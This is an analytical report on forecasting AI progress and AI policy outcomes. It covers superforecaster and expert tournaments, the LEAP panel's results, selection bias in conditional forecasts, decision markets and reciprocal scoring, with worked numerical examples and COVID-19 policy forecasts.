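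The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers gave prizes for arguments that helped others forecast more accurately.

The organisers could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to award prizes, so for questions about those years they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, and people with high scores gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. Low estimates may therefore be more accurate. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have spent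 a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their scores may reflect familiarity with their colleagues' views rather than skill at forecasting AI.

The groups' median forecasts on AI were far apart:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
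| Year with a 50% chance that "advanced AI" exists | 2060 | 2046 |

"Advanced AI" here means a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at job-interview level and learn a difficult Atari game quickly.

The 2023 workshop's estimate of 2%, which is directly comparable with the first row, is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate and nearly six times the AI experts'. GPT-4 came out between the two exercises, which may explain some of the gap, and the choice of participants probably explains a good deal of it too. Anyone who quotes one crowd forecast of AI catastrophe by 2030 is choosing among very different estimates, perhaps without knowing it.

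*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that a survey after the tournament also found some of the long-range forecasts incompatible. The survey defined "transformative AI" as AI in a world where annual output grows by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave this a median probability of 3.8% by 2070. Asked separately about growth of more than 15% by 2100, they gave 3%, even though a later deadline cannot lower the probability. AI experts were less consistent, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Individuals may have been more consistent than these medians, but rewording the question without changing the event was enough to change the experts' answer threefold.

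### What the tournament's first results show

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how participants did. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
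| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, possibly because they know more about AI, but the climate questions suggest that they may simply be more optimistic about whatever they work on. The price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million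 from experts. In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

The four AI results also count as fewer than four separate mistakes, because a forecaster who underestimated how quickly language models would improve in general would have been wrong about all of them. With so few independent surprises, the tournament is good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress between 2022 and 2025, but weaker evidence that the same people will underestimate it over the next three years.

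Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Organisers of policy exercises could easily show participants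 the trend-based forecast before they answer, and publish it beside the crowd's.

The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. If the most accurate short-range forecasters had agreed about existential risk, their view would have deserved extra weight. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on risk by 2100. The superforecasters' record, weak on AI benchmarks and strong in geopolitics, therefore gives little reason to dismiss or accept their low estimates of extinction risk.

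More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

### The expert panel since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better suited to finding out who is right about AI, because it asks for new forecasts every month and many of its questions resolve within a year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the group includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

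Some results are already available. The figures below come from the institute and from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd writes about AI and sits on the panel. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon, measured by the non-profit METR, is the length of software task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need.

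| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
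| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest failure. AI systems passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 about four years early. A policymaker who looked only at the median would have missed the minority of experts who expected a much higher score. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts had a central forecast of at least 90% by 2030, which is close to the eventual score, though they expected AI to reach it later than it did.

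The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on the programming benchmark only by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader replied that the hard set contained 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The four leading models had each solved one before, and together they had solved three different problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the benchmark's problems change over time. The forecast was too low on either figure, but two or three extra problems are not much evidence about the pace of AI in general.

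The experts' forecast for the time horizon was only slightly above a result that METR published with more than seven months of the year left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published the new result before the survey closed on 11 May, so half a year of expected progress appeared in the data in less than three weeks.

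The forecast of AI use at work was too low for a different reason. Murphy and colleagues say that the institute showed panelists a starting figure of 2% of US work hours for late 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. The paper's later version implied about 4.1%. If Todd's comparison uses the same series, most panelists expected use to double in about a year, from 2% to 4%, but it grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. They underestimated the level because their starting figure was too low, but they overestimated the rate of growth, so this should not be counted as another case of forecasters being too cautious about AI.

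Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, superforecasters and the public most of all. His evidence is strongest on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated it and may take years to do so. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

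But he compares a handful of questions rather than scoring the whole panel, and his own article includes counterexamples. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found better results over a single year. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were fairly close on two tests of computer use and programming, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

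One group predicted the FrontierMath score a year ahead almost exactly, while the panel thought a score of 75% would take until 2030. People seem to have had a reasonable idea of current progress and then assumed it would slow down. Todd says he made a version of this mistake. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend held.

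Scenarios with dates and numbers can also be compared with events. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes an unusually rapid path to AGI, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annual rate at around $65 billion. He estimates that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. It would therefore have been a poor choice for a planner who used scenarios only to prepare for extreme cases.

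One of LEAP's best-known numbers, however, can't be scored as the probability it was first reported to be. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The question had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. These are different quantities, because someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" is also sure that most won't. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, and the institute corrected the wording.

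The panel's main advantage over a single workshop is that its members can publicly revise their forecasts. The workshop's forecasts record what five or six people thought in the spring of 2023. In the spring of 2026, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Superforecasters now expect a time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. In 2022, they had expected slower progress than experts on nearly every AI question.

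### Policy forecasts built on a wrong timeline

Errors about the pace of AI most distort forecasts that contain a date. For example, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 depends on what AI can do before then. If forecasters expect a dangerous ability in 2040 and AI develops it in 2028, their estimate of that chance will be too low even if they understand the danger perfectly.

The 2022 tournament shows how large this effect could be. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. They put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, and the same people's overall estimate of extinction from AI was 0.225%. Let x be the risk if AGI does not arrive by 2070. Then:

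0.01 × 0.13 + x × 0.87 = 0.00225, which gives x = 0.0011, or about 0.11%.

Now suppose they adopted a faster timeline and changed nothing else. The LEAP experts' answers in 2026 imply roughly a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, since they gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it exists before 2100 and, in that case, a 75% chance of its arriving by 2065. With 60% in place of 13%, the superforecasters' overall risk would be:

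0.01 × 0.60 + 0.0011 × 0.40 = 0.0064, or about 0.64%.

The risk nearly triples, although nobody has become more pessimistic about what AGI would do. The calculation is only illustrative, because the surveys defined AGI differently and the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. Still, it shows that people who are wrong only about timing could badly mislead a government about the size of a risk.

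It also shows why a conditional forecast can be right despite that mistake. The 1% estimate already assumes that AGI arrives, so someone who thought this unlikely before 2070 could be completely wrong about the date and still right about what would follow. Policy exercises mostly need judgments about what would follow. A legislator who asks what a licensing law would do in a world with very capable AI can use an answer from a forecaster who doubted that such a world was near.

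This is a good defense of many conditional forecasts, but it works only if the condition specifies the details that affect the outcome. "AGI by 2070" includes arrival in 2030 and in 2069. Arrival in 2030 leaves seventy years for something to go wrong before 2100 and very little time to prepare. If a forecaster had imagined a date near 2070, faster progress could change the 1% as well.

A policy's effect often depends on whether it arrives before the danger does. A rule might cut the chance of some misuse from 80% to 40% if it takes effect before the necessary models spread, and do nothing if it comes later. Forecasters who see a 10% chance that the rule will be late should put the probability of misuse with the rule at 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 40% = 44%. If they see a 60% chance that it will be late, the answer is 64%. The apparent benefit of the same rule falls from 36 percentage points to 16.

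The workshop also made forecasts about export controls, meaning a proposed US ban on open-sourcing powerful models. Participants thought it slightly more likely than not that no open model would match GPT-4 by 2027. One did by July 2024, and within months a Chinese company, which a US ban would not have covered, had released another. A ban adopted in 2026 could still have kept stronger American models from spreading, but it could not have recalled the models that people had already downloaded. Participants may have assumed there would be fewer of these when they forecast a 60% chance of self-improvement with both policies in place.

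Organisers can reduce the problem by replacing calendar dates with stages of AI development. Instead of asking about misuse by 2030, they could ask about misuse within two years of the first model to pass a stated test, with and without the rule in force at that point. An error about when the model appears would then matter much less. However, the test has to track the ability that makes misuse possible, which is hard to ensure. By September 2026, AI systems had reached FrontierMath scores that experts had expected around 2030 or later, but the large effects on employment and output that many people associate with such systems had not appeared. A forecaster told in 2025 to assume a score of 94% would probably have imagined a more transformed economy than the one that existed when AI reached that score.

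## Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of a policy's effect

Forecasters who answer a conditional question estimate how often harm occurs in the futures where a government adopts a policy. A legislator deciding how to vote needs to know how often harm would occur if the policy were adopted regardless of the circumstances. These two numbers can be very different. A larger or more skilled crowd doesn't remove the difference, because even a perfect forecaster would answer the two questions differently.

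### A helpful policy that looks harmful

Suppose AI will turn out to be either dangerous or fairly safe, with equal probability, and nobody yet knows which. A government is considering a licensing law that would cut the chance of serious harm by a quarter in either case. It is more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous, because accidents alarm voters. (The 2023 workshop's participants expected a similar pattern for compute restrictions.)

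| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is like this | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government passes the law | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of serious harm without the law | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of serious harm with the law | 30% | 7.5% |

Now imagine 800 futures, 400 of each kind. The government passes the law in 120 dangerous futures and 40 safe ones.

- With the law, serious harm occurs in 36 of the 120 dangerous futures and 3 of the 40 safe ones. That is 39 out of 160, or 24.4%.
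- Without the law, it occurs in 112 of the 280 dangerous futures and 36 of the 360 safe ones. That is 148 out of 640, or 23.1%.

A forecaster who knew all this would correctly put the chance of harm at 24.4% with the law and 23.1% without it, and the law would seem to make harm slightly more likely. But harm would occur in 150 of the 800 futures (18.75%) if the government passed the law in all of them, and in 200 (25%) if it never passed the law. So the law lowers the risk by 6.25 percentage points. The law looks harmful because 75% of the futures with it are dangerous, compared with about 44% of those without it.

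Researchers who study causation write the forecaster's number as P(harm | law) and the legislator's as P(harm | do(law)). The "do" means that someone brings the law about from outside, so its existence reveals nothing else about the world. The gap between the two is selection bias. Its size depends on how much more often the government acts in one kind of world than in the other:

| Law passed if AI is dangerous | Law passed if AI is safe | Harm with the law | Harm without it | Apparent effect |
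|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 6 points lower (correct) |
| 15% | 10% | 21.0% | 24.6% | 4 points lower |
| 20% | 10% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 2 points lower |
| 30% | 10% | 24.4% | 23.1% | 1 point higher |
| 10% | 30% | 13.1% | 26.9% | 14 points lower |

Even a modest difference in adoption, 15% against 10%, makes the forecasts understate the benefit by over 40%. In the last row, the bias makes the law's benefit look more than twice as large as it is. This could happen if safety laws are passed mostly by governments whose developers would be careful anyway, or by governments that pass several other safety laws at the same time. A reader can't tell from the pair of forecasts alone whether they overstate or understate the benefit.

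The same problem arises in other policy areas. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A mandate might reduce deaths, but a rising death toll also makes a mandate more likely. Forecasters who are sure that masks save lives could therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

The bias can also make a choice appear to have an effect when it has none. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical US presidential election in which North Korea has a 2/7 chance of launching a nuclear attack, and the election result does not affect that chance. Only Kim Jong Un would launch an attack, and Hillary Clinton is more likely to win if he is still in power. The correct conditional forecasts of an attack are therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if her opponent wins. Voters who relied on these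 forecasts would reject Clinton even though electing her would not raise the risk.

One remedy is to ask about each set of circumstances separately. In the licensing example, forecasters would estimate harm with the law in a dangerous world (30%) and in a safe one (7.5%). The organisers would then weight the answers by how likely each world is before the government decides:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 7.5% = 18.75%.

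This works if the organisers know which circumstances matter. According to *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, it is probably impractical, because people will disagree about which circumstances to include and the number of questions grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, and each needs a forecast with the policy and another without it.

### Markets that guide decisions

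Most of the debate about this problem concerns markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to guide decisions. In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen under each option, the decision maker chooses an option after seeing the prices, and the organisers cancel and refund all bets on the options not chosen. Hanson calls government by decision markets "futarchy".

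Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, accepts that these prices estimate what will happen given a decision, which can differ from what the decision would cause. He illustrates this with a board that is considering whether to fire a chief executive. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Traders think two situations are equally likely, and the board knows which one is real:

| | Share price if the board fires the CEO | Share price if the board keeps the CEO | What the board does |
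|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is bad | $80 | $40 | Fires |
| The CEO is good | $90 | $100 | Keeps |

Traders expect a share price of $80 if the board fires the CEO and $100 if it keeps the CEO, because the board fires the CEO only in the bad situation. A shareholder who knows no more than the traders should vote to fire, because the average price across the good and bad situations is $85 after a firing and $70 otherwise. A shareholder who took the traders' forecasts as advice would vote to keep the CEO.

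Hanson designed his example as a worst case and thinks the problem is generally rare. In his view, it arises only when the decision maker uses information that the prices don't yet reflect. He therefore recommends letting market prices determine the decision, or letting the decision makers trade so that prices reflect what they know. He would also announce clearly when the decision will be made and pay more for information just before then.

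These conditions are reasonable for a company that runs a market on a decision it will make next week. In this report's policy exercises, by contrast, forecasters answer years before any government acts, and the government makes its choice using information that appears in the meantime, such as the accidents that made the licensing law more likely. Even if Hanson is right that the bias is rare in well-run decision markets, it could be common in forecasts about AI policy.

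Critics argue that the bias survives even if the decision maker promises to follow the prices. Suppose officials must choose between two safety rules. Everyone agrees that rule A has a 60% chance of working. Rule B depends on a disputed mechanism. There is a 55% chance that the rule is certain to work and a 45% chance that it is certain to fail. A laboratory will settle the dispute before the market closes.

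The officials will choose rule B if the laboratory finds that it works, and rule A if not. A contract that pays $1 if they choose B and it works, and refunds the trader if they choose A, is therefore worth nearly $1. A contract on rule A is worth only 60 cents. Until the laboratory reports, the contract on B is priced well above the contract on A, although B is less likely to work.

The officials still choose well, because everyone knows whether B works by the time they decide. The rule they choose succeeds 55% + 45% × 60% = 82% of the time. The officials need only the final prices, but this doesn't help anyone who reads the prices earlier or wants to know how much better one option is than another.

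Critics also make a theoretical argument. Suppose traders believe that a market approves an emergency bank rescue only when many participants privately expect a crisis. Approval would then be bad news about the economy, so traders would expect worse outcomes after a rescue than without one, and the market could reject a rescue that would have helped. A trader who bet only on the rescue's own effect would lose money. Hanson answers that there is no bias once prices reflect everything the traders know. The disagreement is about whether prices reach that point before the market closes. Hanson says that theory can only go so far and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

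### Randomising the decision

If a lottery decides whether the government adopts a policy, forecasters can't infer anything about the state of the world from its adoption, so the selection bias disappears. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, if both show one, tossing a coin to decide. Comparing forecasts for the two results of the toss would then give an estimate of the policy's effect. More recently, he has suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a decision market would otherwise adopt, since cancelling a change at random usually does less harm than imposing one.

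A reader of Hanson's post asked whether traders would have to bet specifically on the random rejections for this to work. The licensing example suggests they would. Of the 160 futures in which the government passes the law, a lottery blocks 8, of which 6 are dangerous. Adding these 8 to the 640 futures that already had no law raises the chance of harm without the law only from 23.1% to 23.2%. Among the 8 alone, however, the chance of harm is 32.5%, compared with 24.4% with the law. This comparison correctly shows that the law cuts the chance of harm by a quarter in the kinds of future where the government wants to pass it.

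Cancelled bets also give experts a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to forecast thinks solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the market forecast for wind.

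If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and cancels the bets on solar. The expert then earns nothing, having corrected only the solar forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and pays the expert for correcting the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3. The expected gain from lying is 2/9 on the scoring scale that Chen and colleagues use.

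In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues had already found a way to remove this incentive. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every option some chance, though the best-looking option can have most of it. The organisers then divide each forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen option had. Forecasts about an option with a 5% chance are therefore scored only 5% of the time, but those scores are multiplied by 20. On average, a good forecast about an unlikely option scores as much as one about a likely option, so forecasters no longer benefit from steering the decision.

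The same weighting also removes selection bias. Suppose real lotteries decided whether the law passed, with the 30% and 10% from the licensing example as the chances. Each dangerous future with the law would count 1/0.30 times, or about 3.3, and each safe one would count 10 times. The 120 dangerous futures and the 40 safe ones would then each have a total weight of 400 as a group, and the forecaster's best answer would be 18.75%, the number the legislator needs.

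Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring method can always reward honesty in a decision market only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker must therefore sometimes take an action that is forecast to be worse. Making this less likely costs more money, because an option with a 1% chance requires payments 100 times the normal size, and the organiser's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

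Hanson's dice avoid these large payments but make manipulation cheap. If bets count only 1% of the time, a firm that would profit from a policy can bet $10 million to push up the policy's price and expect to lose at most $100,000.

Some later designs have weaker requirements. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know how the decision maker will choose, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that when at least two forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, the decision maker can randomise over only some of the options and still reward honest forecasts about those options. Chen and colleagues' 2014 article considers asking one expert to recommend an action instead of forecasting the result of each. With suitable pay, such as a share of the profit, the expert does best by recommending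 what the decision maker would most prefer, and the decision maker doesn't need to randomise. But the decision maker then has no reliable forecast for the alternatives.

A company can choose between two suppliers by tossing a coin. Governments sometimes run randomised trials of policies that apply to individuals or towns, but they are very unlikely to decide on a national ban or an arms control treaty at random. If a policy were chosen at random, a conditional forecast could estimate its effect, but this is impractical for most of the AI policies that forecasters have considered.

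### Questions that nobody scores

Forecasting platforms that don't pay in cash have a milder version of the same incentive problem, because they also annul questions about policies that nobody adopts. If every policy had a 7% chance of passing, as the workshop estimated for API restrictions, a platform would annul 93% of its questions about what happens if a policy passes.

Suppose a policy has a 7% chance of being adopted, and an afternoon of research would improve a forecaster's Brier score by 0.05, whether the question is about the world with the policy or without it. Only the question whose condition is met gets scored, so the expected improvement is 0.05 × 0.93 = 0.0465 for researching the world without the policy and 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0035 for researching the world with it. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore research the world without the policy, which policymakers probably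 already understand better. An organiser who wanted 30 scored forecasts about adopted policies, to judge the forecasters' skill, would need to ask about roughly 430 policies, each with the same 7% chance of adoption.

Even when a conditional question is scored, the scoring rewards the wrong number for estimating a policy's effect. In the licensing example, harm occurs 24.4% of the time when the government passes the law. Over many such cases, a forecaster who says 24.4% can expect a Brier score of 0.184, while one who says 18.75%, the chance of harm if the government imposed the law everywhere, can expect a worse score of 0.188. So a platform that scored its conditional questions perfectly would gradually train forecasters to include the selection bias in their answers.

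### Asking about immediate adoption

Karger and colleagues instead propose asking forecasters to estimate the outcome twice, first as things stand and then assuming that the government implements the policy immediately, with everything else equal in the short run. Forecasters don't have to consider what political events would lead to a mask mandate, for example, because they assume it starts now. The difference between the two answers is the policy's estimated effect.

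The word "immediately" matters because the effect of a delayed policy depends on what happens before it starts. In March 2020, someone considering a mandate that would start in March 2021 would have had to imagine every way the pandemic could go in between and estimate the mandate's effect in each.

The choice of baseline also matters, because a forecast of the outcome as things stand includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy anyway. In the licensing example, the overall chance of harm is 23.4%, so comparing it with 18.75% gives a benefit of under 5 points. The full effect is 6.25 points, because the baseline includes a one-in-five chance that the law passes. Karger and colleagues note that organisers can correct for this by adding a third question, conditional on the government not implementing the policy.

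The wording helps a great deal, but "all else equal" doesn't fully specify what forecasters should hold fixed. A mask mandate's effect depends on how many people obey it, and few might obey a mandate imposed overnight in a country that doesn't want one. Forecasters have to decide whether "all else" includes public support. For some AI policies, the instruction barely makes sense. A treaty between the United States and China exists only if both governments want it, so it is hard to imagine a world with the treaty and otherwise unchanged politics. The method suits measures that one government could adopt tomorrow, such as a reporting rule imposed by executive order.

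### Scoring forecasters against each other

The new question is difficult in its own way, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without the policy. Karger and colleagues therefore use reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament later adopted for its long-range questions. They recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

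The reasoning is that if the others are good forecasters who are trying hard, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the true one. Forecasters will not necessarily do so, as Karger and colleagues show with an invented example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If each expects the others to answer zero, nobody gains by working harder. The incentive changes if Anna always works hard, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working carefully too.

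A more general model allows for uncertainty. Forecasters care about three things, which the model combines as

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f is the person's forecast, θ is the true answer and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. The number α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for agreement, and C(e) is the burden of effort e. More effort gives the forecaster more precise evidence about θ. If each person's evidence is noisy but right on average, it is also their best guess at what everyone else's evidence shows, so they do best by reporting it honestly. A larger prize then gives them a reason to work harder.

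The argument assumes that the evidence is right on average. If everyone relies on the same flawed model and their evidence centres on θ + b, they will all forecast about θ + b and still collect their prizes. Larger teams bring the two medians closer together but do not change the error b.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which the method could fail, and suggest protections against each.

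1. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. Choosing people with good records makes this less likely.
2. They may know something that the other team doesn't and leave it out of their forecasts. Large teams help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
3. They may be lazy. Organisers can require visible contributions to the team's discussion and ask outside judges to rate the reasoning.
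4. They may cheat by coordinating with a friend on the other team. Keeping the teams anonymous helps, as does comparing each person with several teams.

The protection against forecasters ignoring their private knowledge weakens quickly as groups get smaller. Karger and colleagues used teams of twelve. If each member has a 90% chance of missing a fact, the chance that all twelve miss it is 0.9¹², or 28%. A specialist who knows something important about AI would then have good reason to leave it out of their forecast.

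### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity, they gave a central estimate and four other points that showed how uncertain they were. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the Brier group, the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and in the control group, to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

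The table gives each group's median error on a scale where zero is the control group's average error and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its average.

| Group | People | Error of central estimates | Error of all five estimates | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
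| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Karger and colleagues chose accuracy on the central estimates in advance as their main measure. On that measure, the reciprocal group was almost exactly as accurate as the Brier group (p = 0.40) and clearly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001). Across all five estimates, the Brier group was somewhat more accurate than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring therefore gave most, and perhaps all, of the benefit of Brier scoring.

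The benefit was fairly small in either case. Scoring people improved the median central estimate by a little under 0.2 on this scale, while superforecasters beat the scored groups by about 0.35. An organiser with a limited budget might therefore gain more by finding better forecasters than by changing how forecasters are paid.

Karger and colleagues probably also helped the reciprocal group by telling its members in the instructions that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The experiment therefore tested the scoring rule together with advice on how to respond to it. The questions were also easier than most policy questions, since they covered a few weeks and came with links to past data. The results show that people will work for a reciprocal reward, but don't show that anyone can estimate a policy's effect.

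### Thirteen pandemic policies

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues tried the method on a real decision. They recruited two teams of about a dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting exercises. Over two weeks, participants forecast how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 in 2020, first as things stood and then under each of 11 nationwide policies and two combinations of policies. They assumed that each policy would start immediately. They worked alone for four days before they could see their teammates' forecasts and arguments.

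The "deaths prevented" column gives the published median estimates for 2020. The last column is the median forecast as things stood minus the median forecast under each policy, both from the same paper.

| Policy | Deaths prevented | Difference between medians |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term package: mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks | 48,000 | 48,800 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
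| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Long-term package: closed schools, vaccine prize and contact tracing | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Production and free distribution of masks | 16,500 | 25,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 | 20,000 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 | 18,700 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 | 15,000 |
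| Hiring a million contact tracers | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The short-term package and the stay-at-home order rank highest under both methods of calculation, but much of the remaining ranking depends on the method. The ban on gatherings of more than 10 is third in one column and sixth in the other, and the calculated number of deaths prevented by the vaccine prize is either zero or 15,000. A government could reasonably have used these forecasts to separate the strongest options from the weakest, but not to choose between closing restaurants and paying for tests.

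The estimates for packages contain information that separate estimates for each policy would not. The estimates for the three parts of the short-term package, each acting alone, add up to 64,750 deaths prevented, but participants expected all three together to prevent only 48,000. They evidently thought the measures would partly overlap, since a mask prevents fewer infections when people are at home.

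The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is encouraging, because a ranking would be useless if it changed completely with a new team. But members of each team earned money by predicting the other team's answers, and both teams used the same published models and news. Their agreement shows that the method gives stable answers, but they would have agreed just as closely if their shared sources had been wrong.

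Karger and colleagues therefore compared the ranking with later research on the pandemic. Sharma and colleagues studied 114 areas in Europe and found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings fit the forecasts. Other studies found only weak evidence for contact tracing, which forecasters had also placed near the bottom. The stay-at-home order fits less well, because participants thought it was the best single policy, but several studies found weak evidence for such orders compared with other measures.

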